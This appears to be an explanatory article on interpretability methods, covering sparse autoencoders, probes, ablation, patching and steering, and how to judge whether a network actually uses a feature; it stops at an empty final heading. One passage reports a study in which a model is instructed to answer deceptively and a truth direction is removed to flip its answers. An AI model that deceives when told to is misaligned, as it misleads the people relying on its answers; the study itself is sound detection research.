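# How to tell which learned features a neural network routinely uses

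## Features, and how researchers find and change them

A neural network turns an input into an output by computing long lists of numbers, called activations, which are new for each input. A feature is a pattern in the activations that stands for some property of the input or the coming output, such as the text being in French or the subject of the sentence being plural. The pattern is usually a direction, meaning a fixed set of proportions among the activations, and the feature is more active the further the activations extend along it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks by their internal parts, can now find thousands of these features, but it is harder to tell which ones a network relies on when it processes ordinary inputs. A pattern can track a property of the text even if nothing later in the network depends on it. Some patterns also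 change the output when an experimenter activates them but may rarely become active otherwise.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a very small language model, a network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It reports a direction that becomes active on Arabic script. Arabic made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the direction was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. These figures show that the direction tracks Arabic, but not that the model uses it. The method that found the direction used only activations, not the model's predictions, so the direction could in principle have reflected a regularity in the training text without affecting those predictions.

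Bricken and colleagues therefore ran two tests. When they removed the direction's contribution on Arabic text, the model predicted the Arabic tokens less well. When they gave the model the numbers from one to ten and forced the direction to the highest value they had observed, the continuation shifted toward Arabic script. The removal is evidence about what the model does with Arabic text. The second test is less informative because the direction would normally be inactive on a list of numbers, so the result is evidence only about what the direction can do.

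### Layers, neurons and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first converts each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes each position by itself. Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so that after layer $i$

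$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)},$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the attention output and $m^{(i)}$ the MLP output. After the last layer the model converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The higher the logit, the more probable the model makes that token.

The MLP block expands the residual stream into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back to the width of the stream. A neuron is one position in the longer list, and its activation is the number there after the nonlinearity. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, explain that a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, so each neuron has its own direction.

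### Superposition

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts, so labelling each neuron with one concept is not enough to find a network's features. For example, one neuron in the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions. When the features were usually all present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was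 rare, the network could store more than two, but they interfered with one another somewhat, and a nonlinear step had to filter out the interference.

Superposition is one possible explanation for the observation that neurons are polysemantic. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains the distinction. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, and each feature's direction lies at 45 degrees to both neurons' axes. Both neurons then help represent both features, even though there are no more features than dimensions and a simple rotation would separate them. Bricken and colleagues give an example with only one neuron, which can only be on or off. Four equally common contexts A, B, C and D each require a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts the next token perfectly in A and assigns equal probability to three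 tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two contexts, even though there is no superposition.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent. It approximates a feature and is not itself a part of the original network. Given an activation vector $x$, the SAE first encodes it, computing how active each latent $i$ is:

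$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

$W_e$ is a matrix of learned weights, $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Then the SAE decodes, adding up each latent's direction $d_i$ in proportion to its activation:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on total latent activation, $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$. The penalty makes the autoencoder sparse by pushing most latents to zero on any given token.

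In a small example, each activation $x$ has two numbers, and there are three latents with directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (-0.6, -0.8)$. If the rows of $W_e$ equal these directions and the offsets are zero, encoding takes the dot product of $x$ with each direction and sets negative results to zero. For $x = (-3, -4)$, the dot products are $-3$, $-4$ and $5$, so only latent 3 is active. Decoding gives $5 \times (-0.6, -0.8) = (-3, -4)$, which equals $x$ exactly. For $x = (2, 0)$, only latent 1 is active, and the reconstruction is again exact.

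If both properties occur together, then $x = 2d_1 + 5d_3 = (-1, -4)$, and the dot products are $-1$, $-4$ and $3.8$. Latent 3 fires at 3.8 when it should fire at 5, and latent 1 does not fire although its property is present. The reconstruction is $(-2.28, -3.04)$, which is 1.6 away from $x$. These errors are an example of interference. Three directions can share a plane as long as their properties seldom occur together.

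### Four interventions

Finding a latent or a neuron shows at most that it tracks something. To learn what it does, researchers change its value and observe the effect on an output measure $m$, often the difference between the logits of two candidate tokens. The notation $m(x;\,\mathrm{do}(v=c))$ means the value of $m$ when the model runs on input $x$ with the unit $v$ forced to the value $c$ and everything after $v$ recomputed. For example, in the earlier toy SAE, latent 3 has an activation of 5 when $x = (-3,-4)$. If $m$ is $-2$ times the second number in $x$, then $m = 8$ for this input.

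Ablation removes a unit's contribution. The experimenter sets the unit to a constant $c$, either zero or the unit's average over a dataset, and records

$$\Delta_{\text{ablate}} = m(x;\,\mathrm{do}(v = c)) - m(x).$$

Setting latent 3 to zero lowers the measure from 8 to 0. If the latent's average is 1, setting it to that average lowers the measure to 1.6. Researchers can use the average instead of zero because the rest of the network may never normally receive a zero from this latent.

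Activation patching replaces the unit's value with the one it takes on a different input $x'$, usually a near copy of $x$ that calls for a different answer:

$$\Delta_{\text{patch}} = m(x;\,\mathrm{do}(v = v(x'))) - m(x)$$

For instance, if $x$ is "The parents" and $x'$ is "The parent", patching tests whether a unit carries the grammatical number that decides between "are" and "is". In the toy case, if latent 3 has the value 2 on the other input, patching in that value lowers the measure by 4.8.

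Attribution patching estimates the same quantity without rerunning the model for every unit. It multiplies the change in activation by the gradient, the rate at which the measure responds to a tiny change in the unit:

$$\Delta_{\text{attr}} = \big(v(x') - v(x)\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

One backward pass computes the gradients for all units. For latent 3, the gradient is 1.6 and the estimate is $(2-5) \times 1.6 = -4.8$. This equals the true effect because the toy measure is a linear function of the latent. Real networks are nonlinear, so the estimate can be inaccurate.

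Steering pushes a feature up while the network runs, commonly by adding a multiple of its direction to the residual stream:

$$r \leftarrow r + \alpha\, d$$

Adding 3 units of $d_3$ in the example raises the measure from 8 to 12.8. Some researchers instead multiply a unit's existing activation, which has no effect when that activation is zero. Adding can turn on a feature where it would never have appeared, and can activate parts of the network that ordinary inputs leave inactive.

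### Neurons or latents

Any count of a network's features, or estimate of the share it uses, depends on what is treated as one feature. Bricken and colleagues chose dictionary sizes from 512 to 131,072 latents when they decomposed one layer of 512 neurons. Two SAEs of equal size also learn partly different latents if their training starts from different random numbers. A finer dictionary can split the role of one latent among several. The Arabic latent did not fire on five sampled instances of the prefix "al-", but another Arabic latent fired on all five. Anyone who ablated only one of the two would underestimate how much the model depends on recognising Arabic.

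SAEs became the standard tool because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. When researchers had GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, the explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203. But an SAE never reconstructs the original activation perfectly, and the remainder goes into an error term that no latent explains. Neurons have no such error term because they are the network's own parts.

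In 2026 several groups went back to neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared neurons with SAE features on circuits, which are small sets of units that suffice to produce a particular behaviour. The main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Arora and colleagues ranked units by attribution, kept the top ones, set all others to their averages, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb survived. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output, after the projection back down, as the "neurons". Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before that projection, where the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, and the circuits shrank by a factor of about 100. A better attribution method closed the remaining gap with SAEs, with about 200 neurons giving nearly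 the full behaviour.

Choosing between a singular and a plural verb in template sentences is a narrow task, so the result does not settle how well neurons work for more complex behaviour. Arora and colleagues did test one such case, using 50 questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. Scaling a single neuron switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of the questions.

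In October, Cammarata made a broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. The essay counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and some 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata holds that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known polysemantic neurons. In the original example, from an image model, a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it, but Cammarata now finds that nothing later in the model uses that combination. On this view, much apparent mixing arises because neurons pick up new triggers by association, as when a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata acknowledges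 that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as a single job.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. It uses the J-lens, a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, *Circuits Updates*, 2026). One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of a Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by these inputs, but its output is simple. It adds "John" in both cases, because the tool is John the Ripper and the Gospel's author is John. Across the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, and its output kept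 roughly the same meaning across most layers. This doesn't show that each neuron has only one function, since a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

Even when researchers agree to count neurons, the number they find in use depends on the counting rule. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer sends a token to a few of many small MLP blocks, or experts. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by 2.9%. That rule left out one expert that is always on. When inneratom-ai (2026) included it in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the same procedure kept about 18% of the active neurons, rather than the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues had reported. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the figure to 12%, for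 the same model and the same allowed rise in loss.

The reply also measured 23 open models of different sizes under that allowance. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. So whether larger models are "cleaner" depends on which of these two measures is used.

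The case for neurons concerns one part of the network, the MLP blocks. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, because the need for compression is much greater there, but not among MLP neurons, because interference would create too much noise. If Linsefors is right, neurons may be an adequate unit for describing what an MLP block computes, but studying the residual stream will still require learned directions of some kind.

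## Present, active and used are three different claims

Interpretability papers often say that a network "has" or "encodes" a feature, whether that feature is a neuron or a learned direction. This can mean that the feature is present, active or used, and each claim needs its own evidence.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the input, such as whether the text is in French, from a network's activations. Let $h(x)$ be the activations on input $x$, and let $z(x)$ be the property. Then $z$ is *present* in $h$ if a probe of a stated kind, usually a linear one, predicts $z(x)$ from $h(x)$ on new inputs more accurately than always guessing the most common answer.

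A feature is *active* on an input if its value there is above some threshold, normally zero, so that $f(x) > 0$.

The network *uses* a feature on an input if the output depends on it, so that forcing the feature to some other value $c$ changes the output measure $m$:

$$m(x;\,\mathrm{do}(f=c)) \neq m(x)$$

A layer of a model might hold enough information to separate French from English almost perfectly, and a French latent might fire on a given sentence. The model could still predict the same next word after an experimenter removes that latent.

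Use also depends on which output $m$ measures. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examined a model that reasons in writing and mentions candidate answers along the way. Swapping in an internal state that belonged to a different candidate changed which candidate the model mentioned next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no intervention. The model clearly used that state to choose its next mention. It is less certain whether the model also used it for the final answer, because the test was exploratory and did not define in advance how small an effect would count as none.

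Whether a network routinely uses a feature depends on the distribution of inputs, $Q$. For example, a latent for Arabic script matters on very few tokens of a mostly English training set but on most tokens of an Arabic newspaper. Anyone claiming that a network routinely uses that latent must first specify which texts count as normal.

### Average contribution, and four cases

Frequency and effect fit into one number if we average the size of the effect over $Q$. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the change in $m$ when an experimenter sets the feature to zero. Where the feature is already zero, this changes nothing, so only the inputs on which it is active count:

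$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\,|\Delta(x)| \;=\; \Pr\big(f(x) > 0\big)\;\times\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\Delta(x)|\;\big|\;f(x) > 0\,\big]$$

The average contribution is therefore the activation frequency times the mean absolute effect when active. Signed effects can cancel: if a feature raises the measure by 2 on half of the inputs where it is active and lowers it by 2 on the other half, its mean signed effect is zero, even though the output depends on it every time. The formula also assumes that the experimenter replaces the feature's value with zero. Replacing it with the feature's average would also change its value on inputs where it was inactive.

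Here are four invented features.

| Feature | Active on | Mean effect when active | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% of tokens | 0.001 | 0.0002 |
| B | 1 token in 100,000 | 5 | 0.00005 |
| C | no tokens, but the output changes when an experimenter forces it on | none to measure | 0 |
| D | many tokens, and a probe decodes its property with 95% accuracy | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the effect is the drop in the correct next token's log-probability. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.9, removing A lowers it to 0.8991 and removing B lowers it to 0.006. Over a million tokens, A's effects add up to 200 and B's to 50. A's average contribution is therefore four times B's, although nobody reading the model's output would notice if A were missing.

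B still matters despite its small average contribution, because the network relies on it heavily on a few inputs, whereas it relies on A slightly on many. People rely on a smoke alarm in the same way, even though it does nothing on most nights. The average hides this difference, so it helps to report the two factors along with their product. Changing $Q$ can also reverse the ranking. If the inputs that trigger B were a hundred times as common, its contribution would be 0.005, which is 25 times A's.

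Forcing C on is like pressing the alarm's test button, which shows that the siren works but not that smoke would set it off. On $Q$, the network does not rely on C, though it might on other inputs. A small sample can make B look like C, because about 90% of 10,000-token samples would contain no example of B.

The network does not rely on D either, if the removal was a fair test. But D is the feature most likely to mislead, because 95% accuracy looks like evidence that the network uses it.

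### What an accurate probe establishes

The argument from decoding to use goes roughly as follows, though each step can fail. A probe predicts the property accurately, so the activations contain it. The network would not carry the property unless the task needed it, so later layers must read it, and they read it along the direction the probe found. The output therefore depends on the property.

A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes on BERT, a Google language model that fills in missing words. Their probe for named entities, such as people and places, reached 93.5% accuracy, but always guessing the most common label would have scored 86.1%.

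A probe can also succeed by detecting a different property that correlates with its target. Many words nearly always belong to one part of speech, so a probe for grammatical category may only be recognising words, as Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Decodability*. They add that comparing the accuracies of two probes does not show which property shapes the activations more. In the speech model wav2vec2-base, their probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. These scores are not directly comparable because the two tasks differ in difficulty and number of classes.

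Shen and colleagues therefore built an "encoding probe", which works in the opposite direction, using linear regression to predict the activations from a full set of known features (speaker, speech sounds, acoustics, syntax and vocabulary). They left out one group of features at a time and measured how much more of the variance went unexplained. Leaving out the speaker increased the unexplained variance less than leaving out speech sounds or acoustics did, even though the speaker was easier to decode. In a version of the model tuned to identify speakers, the top layers contained almost nothing but speaker identity by this measure, although an ordinary probe could still recover speech sounds from them.

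The encoding probe also partly addresses the problem of correlated properties. If syntax decoded well only because it correlates with word identity, removing it while keeping the vocabulary features should not make the probe's predictions worse. It did, in both speech and text models. The comparison between groups is less precise than it looks, though, because a group's measured contribution depends partly on its number of dimensions. When Shen and colleagues cut the vocabulary features from 100 dimensions to 25, their contribution fell to about 57% of its original value.

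The share of variance a feature explains doesn't measure how much a network uses it. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two independent features of a string of bits, one easy to compute and one hard. Each feature determined one of the two outputs, and the network got both right on new inputs, so it used both features. But in the layer just before the outputs, the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%.

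### Information the task does not need

The next step in the argument depends on the assumption that a network contains only the information its task requires. Two 2020 studies tested this assumption by controlling the task.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For some networks they kept only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe of one of these networks could still tell past from present in other sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Chance was 50%.

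Much of that information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, the two scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and still nearly equal. Ravichander and colleagues also devised an artificial task, deciding whether two strings began with the same letter, and inserted the letter *c* at random into half of the strings. A probe detected the *c* well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks retained less information about the *c*, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the explanation.

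Hermann and Lampinen found in *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) that some information is present before training starts. They used images of a large letter built out of small copies of another letter. From one layer of an untrained image network, a linear probe could identify either letter more than 60% of the time, where chance was 4.3%. Training the network to recognise one letter made the other harder to decode, but accuracy stayed above chance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann decoded an easy feature of bit strings from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. That is higher than D's 95%, even though the network had not yet learned to use the feature.

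A network also does not necessarily learn every useful feature. Hermann and Lampinen found that when two features predicted the label equally well, networks represented one far more strongly, favouring colour over shape and shape over texture. The other feature was sometimes harder to decode after training than before.

### Removing the information

Suppose that the property is present and that the task could benefit from it. Whether later layers read it is a causal question, and Elazar and colleagues tried to answer it by deleting the property from BERT's activations. They called the method amnesic probing. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property and removed the directions that it used. For one direction $w$ of length 1, removal means

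$$\tilde{h} = h - (h^\top w)\,w,$$

which leaves everything perpendicular to $w$ unchanged. They then trained a new classifier on what remained, and repeated the process until no classifier did better than guessing the commonest answer. The cleaned activations went into the last part of the model, which predicts the word. As a control, they removed an equal number of random directions, since any large enough deletion does some harm.

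Removing information about parts of speech cut BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while the random control left it at 89.7%. A probe could decode where phrases begin with 85.1% accuracy, against a baseline of 59.3%, but removing that information barely changed word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.0% before and 94.2% after. The information seems to be present in BERT but not used to predict words. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much removal reduced word-prediction accuracy.

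In that test, the input included the word BERT had to predict. Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the word hidden, as in BERT's training. Accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.9% when they removed information about where phrases start, and to 56.2% when they removed information about where phrases end, while the random controls lowered it by less than half a point. So BERT seems to use phrase boundaries slightly when the word is hidden, but not when it is visible. The deletion also came near the end of the model, so earlier layers may already have used the boundaries.

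The apparent effect of deleting a property depends heavily on how much else the method deletes. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. For grammatical dependencies, a property with 41 classes, the original procedure made 779 projections, although BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions. Accuracy dropped from 94.1% to 8.7%. The same number of random projections lowered it further, to 4.7%, so the drop is not evidence that BERT uses dependencies in particular.

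Two methods that disturb the activations less than the original procedure gave a clearer result. Mean projection removes 41 directions, each the difference between the average activation of one class and the average of all the others. LEACE removes all the linear information about the property. Accuracy fell to 79.5% with mean projection and 86.8% with LEACE, while the random controls left it close to 94%. So BERT does use dependency information, but removing it lowers accuracy by somewhere between 7 and 15 points rather than by more than 85.

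A removal that changes nothing is also hard to interpret. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, studied a small network that solves puzzles by repeatedly revising two internal states. On Sudoku, probes could tell with about 88% accuracy whether a cell broke one of the rules. Removing the probes' directions had about as little effect as removing random directions. Removing one whole state at every step lowered the share of correct cells by 19.3 percentage points, so the state mattered.

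This may be another D, or the network may also hold the same information along other directions. Elazar and colleagues had to remove 36 directions before their classifiers could no longer tell whether a word began a phrase, even though that is a yes-or-no property. Rodrigues and Kang favour the view that the computation is spread out. Removing the 50 most active SAE latents lowered the Sudoku score by 3.6 points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.4. Later parts of a network can also make up for a loss. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which later components partly compensated for removed attention heads.

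Steering doesn't show that a network routinely uses a feature, because it may push the feature to a value outside its normal range. *Representation Without Control* (2026) recommends combining a probe with steering, which is a stricter test than either alone, but a feature could pass both parts and still do nothing on ordinary inputs.

### Where the network reads the information

Information can be present in several places while later layers read it from only one. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probes with activation patching across the layers of a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and turns each patch into a token. An extra token, called CLS, gathers information from the others, and the final classifier reads the answer from it. They trained a 12-layer model to count between one and ten black shapes, and it made no errors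 on new images.

They then made pairs of images. In the simplest pair, one image had two objects and the other had only one of them, in the same place. They copied a token from one run into the other, one layer at a time, and checked whether the predicted count changed. Separately, they trained linear probes to read the count from object tokens, background tokens and the CLS token.

In the final layers, probes read the count from object tokens with more than 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens did not change the prediction. This is expected in the very last layer, because no later layer can move information from an object token to the classifier. By the middle layers, a probe could also read the count from the CLS token with about 90% accuracy, but patching that token changed the prediction only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention was still writing new information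 into CLS after the middle layers, so the patched information did not last. If so, later layers revise the middle-layer count using information from the object tokens.

The patterns held across 20 image pairs, but in only one model, which was trained on very simple pictures. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports something similar in larger models that handle both images and text. In Chameleon-7B, decoding worked about equally well at all layers, but interventions worked only in one region. In part of another model, BAGEL, decoding worked only in certain layers, and intervening on the single decoded direction had no effect. Hu and colleagues cite a similar result from neuroscience, where researchers could decode an object's category from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people classified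 the object.

### The probe's direction and the network's features

A probe's weights can point to the wrong features even when the network uses the direction the probe has found. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) began with a direction that separates true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open Google model. Given one statement of each kind, it scores the true one higher 98% of the time. When they instructed the model to answer deceptively and removed the whole direction at layer 20, the model's answer switched between "True" and "False" on 18.1% of statements, so the direction affects behaviour.

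Tiwari and colleagues then used an SAE with 16,384 latents to find out which features carried that effect. If $w$ is the probe's direction, its reading is approximately

$$w^\top h(x) \approx \sum_i f_i(x)\,(w^\top d_i),$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the activation of latent $i$ and $d_i$ its direction. They ranked the latents by alignment, the size of $w^\top d_i$, and again by the size of the gradient of the model's preference between "True" and "False". The top 100 latents in the two rankings had 12 in common. Chance would give fewer than one, but 12 is still a small overlap.

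Finally, they removed sets of 16 latents and recorded both the share of answers that switched and the relative change in the probe's reading.

| Latents removed | Answers that switched | Change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest in the gradient ranking | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Chosen by alignment and activation together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
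| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The aligned latents moved the probe's reading about three times as much as the latents high in both rankings, but switched half as many answers. One reason is that alignment doesn't depend on whether a latent is active. A latent with an alignment of 0.9 and an activation of 0 adds nothing to the probe's reading, while a latent with an alignment of 0.2 and an activation of 10 adds 2. The best set came from a procedure that took activations into account, and its 16 latents switched almost as many answers as removing the whole direction. Tiwari and colleagues fitted that procedure only to the probe's reading, not to the model's answers. So a probe can help find the features a network uses, as long as researchers also check which features are active.

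The main experiment covers one model, one layer and one SAE, so it is unclear how far the result generalises. The gap also narrowed when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the latents on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, removing latents high in both rankings switched 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for latents that ranked high only for the probe. The latents high in both rankings also do not control honesty. In one test of them, 86 of the 90 switches went from "True" to "False", and the model's accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

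### States that matter although a probe reads little from them

The opposite error is to conclude that a network does not use a state because a probe cannot decode it. In the middle layers of Huang and Chang's counting model, probes could read the total count from object tokens only weakly, yet changing those tokens changed the prediction. Huang and Chang used two images, one with a single object and one with that same object plus another. When they copied the shared object's token from the two-object run into the one-object run, the prediction rose from 1 to 2, even though the patch replaced an existing object token rather than adding one. The reverse patch lowered the prediction from 2 to 1.

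These tokens apparently carry a rough signal about the rest of the image, which attention later collects. In another pair, the source image had three objects and the target had one. Copying the shared object's token raised the prediction to two, but never to three. The probing and patching results may also differ partly because the two tests measure different things. The probe was scored on identifying the exact count from ten options, while in the simplest pair the patch only needed to shift the prediction between "one" and "two". A rough signal could be enough for that shift and still give a poor probe score.

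When a probe fails to find a feature, that rules out only the kinds of code the probe could have read. Lampinen and colleagues give an extreme example in *Representation biases*. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, and decrypting the result gives the correct answer. Every step depends on the hidden values, but the encryption is designed to keep them unreadable. Computing this way is too slow for many practical purposes, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar constraints may push brains and neural networks toward simpler codes. The hard feature in their own network, which accounts for 5% of the variance, is a milder and probably more typical case.

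Interventions do not fully solve this problem, because researchers usually intervene on features that a probe or a similar method has already found. They may never test a feature that is hard to decode. A strong intervention on one feature can also overwhelm the contributions of others, so that the feature appears to be the only cause of a behaviour when it is one of several.

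## How often a feature fires

Activation frequency is the easier of the two factors in a feature's average contribution to measure, because it requires no intervention. A researcher runs the network on a corpus and counts the share of tokens on which the feature is active:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_j) > \tau\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens, $\tau$ is a threshold, and the bracketed term equals 1 when the feature's activation exceeds $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. Bricken and colleagues call this share the feature's density and set $\tau$ to zero. The result depends on the corpus, the threshold and the unit of counting.

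Zero is a natural threshold for latents and neurons that pass through a ReLU, but many current models use smoother functions, such as SwiGLU, whose outputs are seldom exactly zero. Song, Mi and colleagues (2023) therefore used two definitions in *PowerInfer*, a system for running language models on home computers. In a ReLU model, a neuron is inactive when its value is zero. In a SwiGLU model, it is inactive when skipping it changes perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by less than 1%. They report that on average 97% of neurons are inactive in the ReLU model OPT-30B and 43% in the SwiGLU model LLaMA2-13B. These figures are not directly comparable, because only the second definition takes account of a neuron's effect on the output.

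In some SAEs, the designer fixes in advance how often latents fire on average. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ most active latents on each token. The one in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) keeps 32 of 4,096, so its latents fire on an average of 0.8% of tokens, regardless of what the speech model contains. Only the differences in frequency between latents are therefore informative about the model.

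A latent's frequency also depends on which tokens are counted. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) studied MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that writes reports on chest X-rays. Before training their SAE, they dropped the fixed wording of the prompt and all but the last token of each image. In one example, this left 176 of 4,348 tokens. A latent that fires on one of those 176 tokens and none of the dropped ones has a frequency of 0.57% over the remaining tokens, but 0.02% over all 4,348.

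Counting documents instead of tokens can also change how common a latent appears to be. Suppose a latent fires on 0.1% of tokens, in documents of 1,000 tokens each. It appears in about 63% of documents if its firings are spread at random, but in only 1% if they come in runs of 100.

### What silence shows

If a feature's true frequency is $p$, the probability that it stays silent on $N$ independent tokens is

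$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}.$$

If a feature fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens, the probability that it never fires in $N$ independent tokens is about $e^{-pN}$. This probability falls to 5% when $pN$ is about 3, so a feature that never fires in $N$ tokens has a 95% upper bound of about $3/N$ on its frequency. For 10 million tokens, the bound is about 1 in 3.3 million. A feature at that bound would still fire about 300 times in a billion tokens, so a feature that doesn't fire in 10 million tokens isn't necessarily dead.

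Papers differ by a factor of more than 10,000 in how much data they use to decide that a neuron or latent is "dead", meaning that it never activates. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) uses one training batch of 8,192 tokens, while Bricken and colleagues checked their latents on 100 million examples.

| Work | Tokens without a firing | Upper bound, if tokens are independent |
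|---|---|---|
| *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns* | 8,192 | 1 in 2,700 |
| Bouzid and colleagues | 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 |
| *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control* | 1 million | 1 in 330,000 |
| Bricken and colleagues | 100 million | 1 in 33 million |

The bound applies to one feature at a time. If a dictionary had 30,000 latents with a true frequency of exactly $3/N$, about 1,500 of them would never fire in the sample and would look dead.

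Neighbouring tokens weaken the bound because they are not independent. A text about Egyptian history is likely to stay on that subject, so its thousandth token adds little information beyond the first few hundred. Suppose 10 million tokens come from 10,000 documents, and a feature fires on half the tokens of any document about a certain subject but nowhere else. If one document in 5,000 is about that subject, the feature's frequency is 1 in 10,000, more than 300 times the supposed upper bound. Yet the sample has a 14% chance of containing no such document. For a feature like this, the bound depends on the number of documents. If the feature never fires in 10,000 documents, its subject could still appear in 3 of every 10,000.

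Bricken and colleagues drew 10 billion tokens, 250 from each of 40 million contexts, and shuffled them before training their SAE. Shuffling makes each training batch more varied, but the tokens are not 10 billion independent samples, because they still come from only 40 million contexts.

A network's training history can provide further evidence. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns* concludes that a neuron's failure to fire over a batch means little at the very start of training, but soon becomes strong evidence that the network could lose the neuron without performing worse, because further training will not bring it into use. However, removing a neuron that fires once in a million tokens would barely change the network's average performance.

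### Dead and very rare latents

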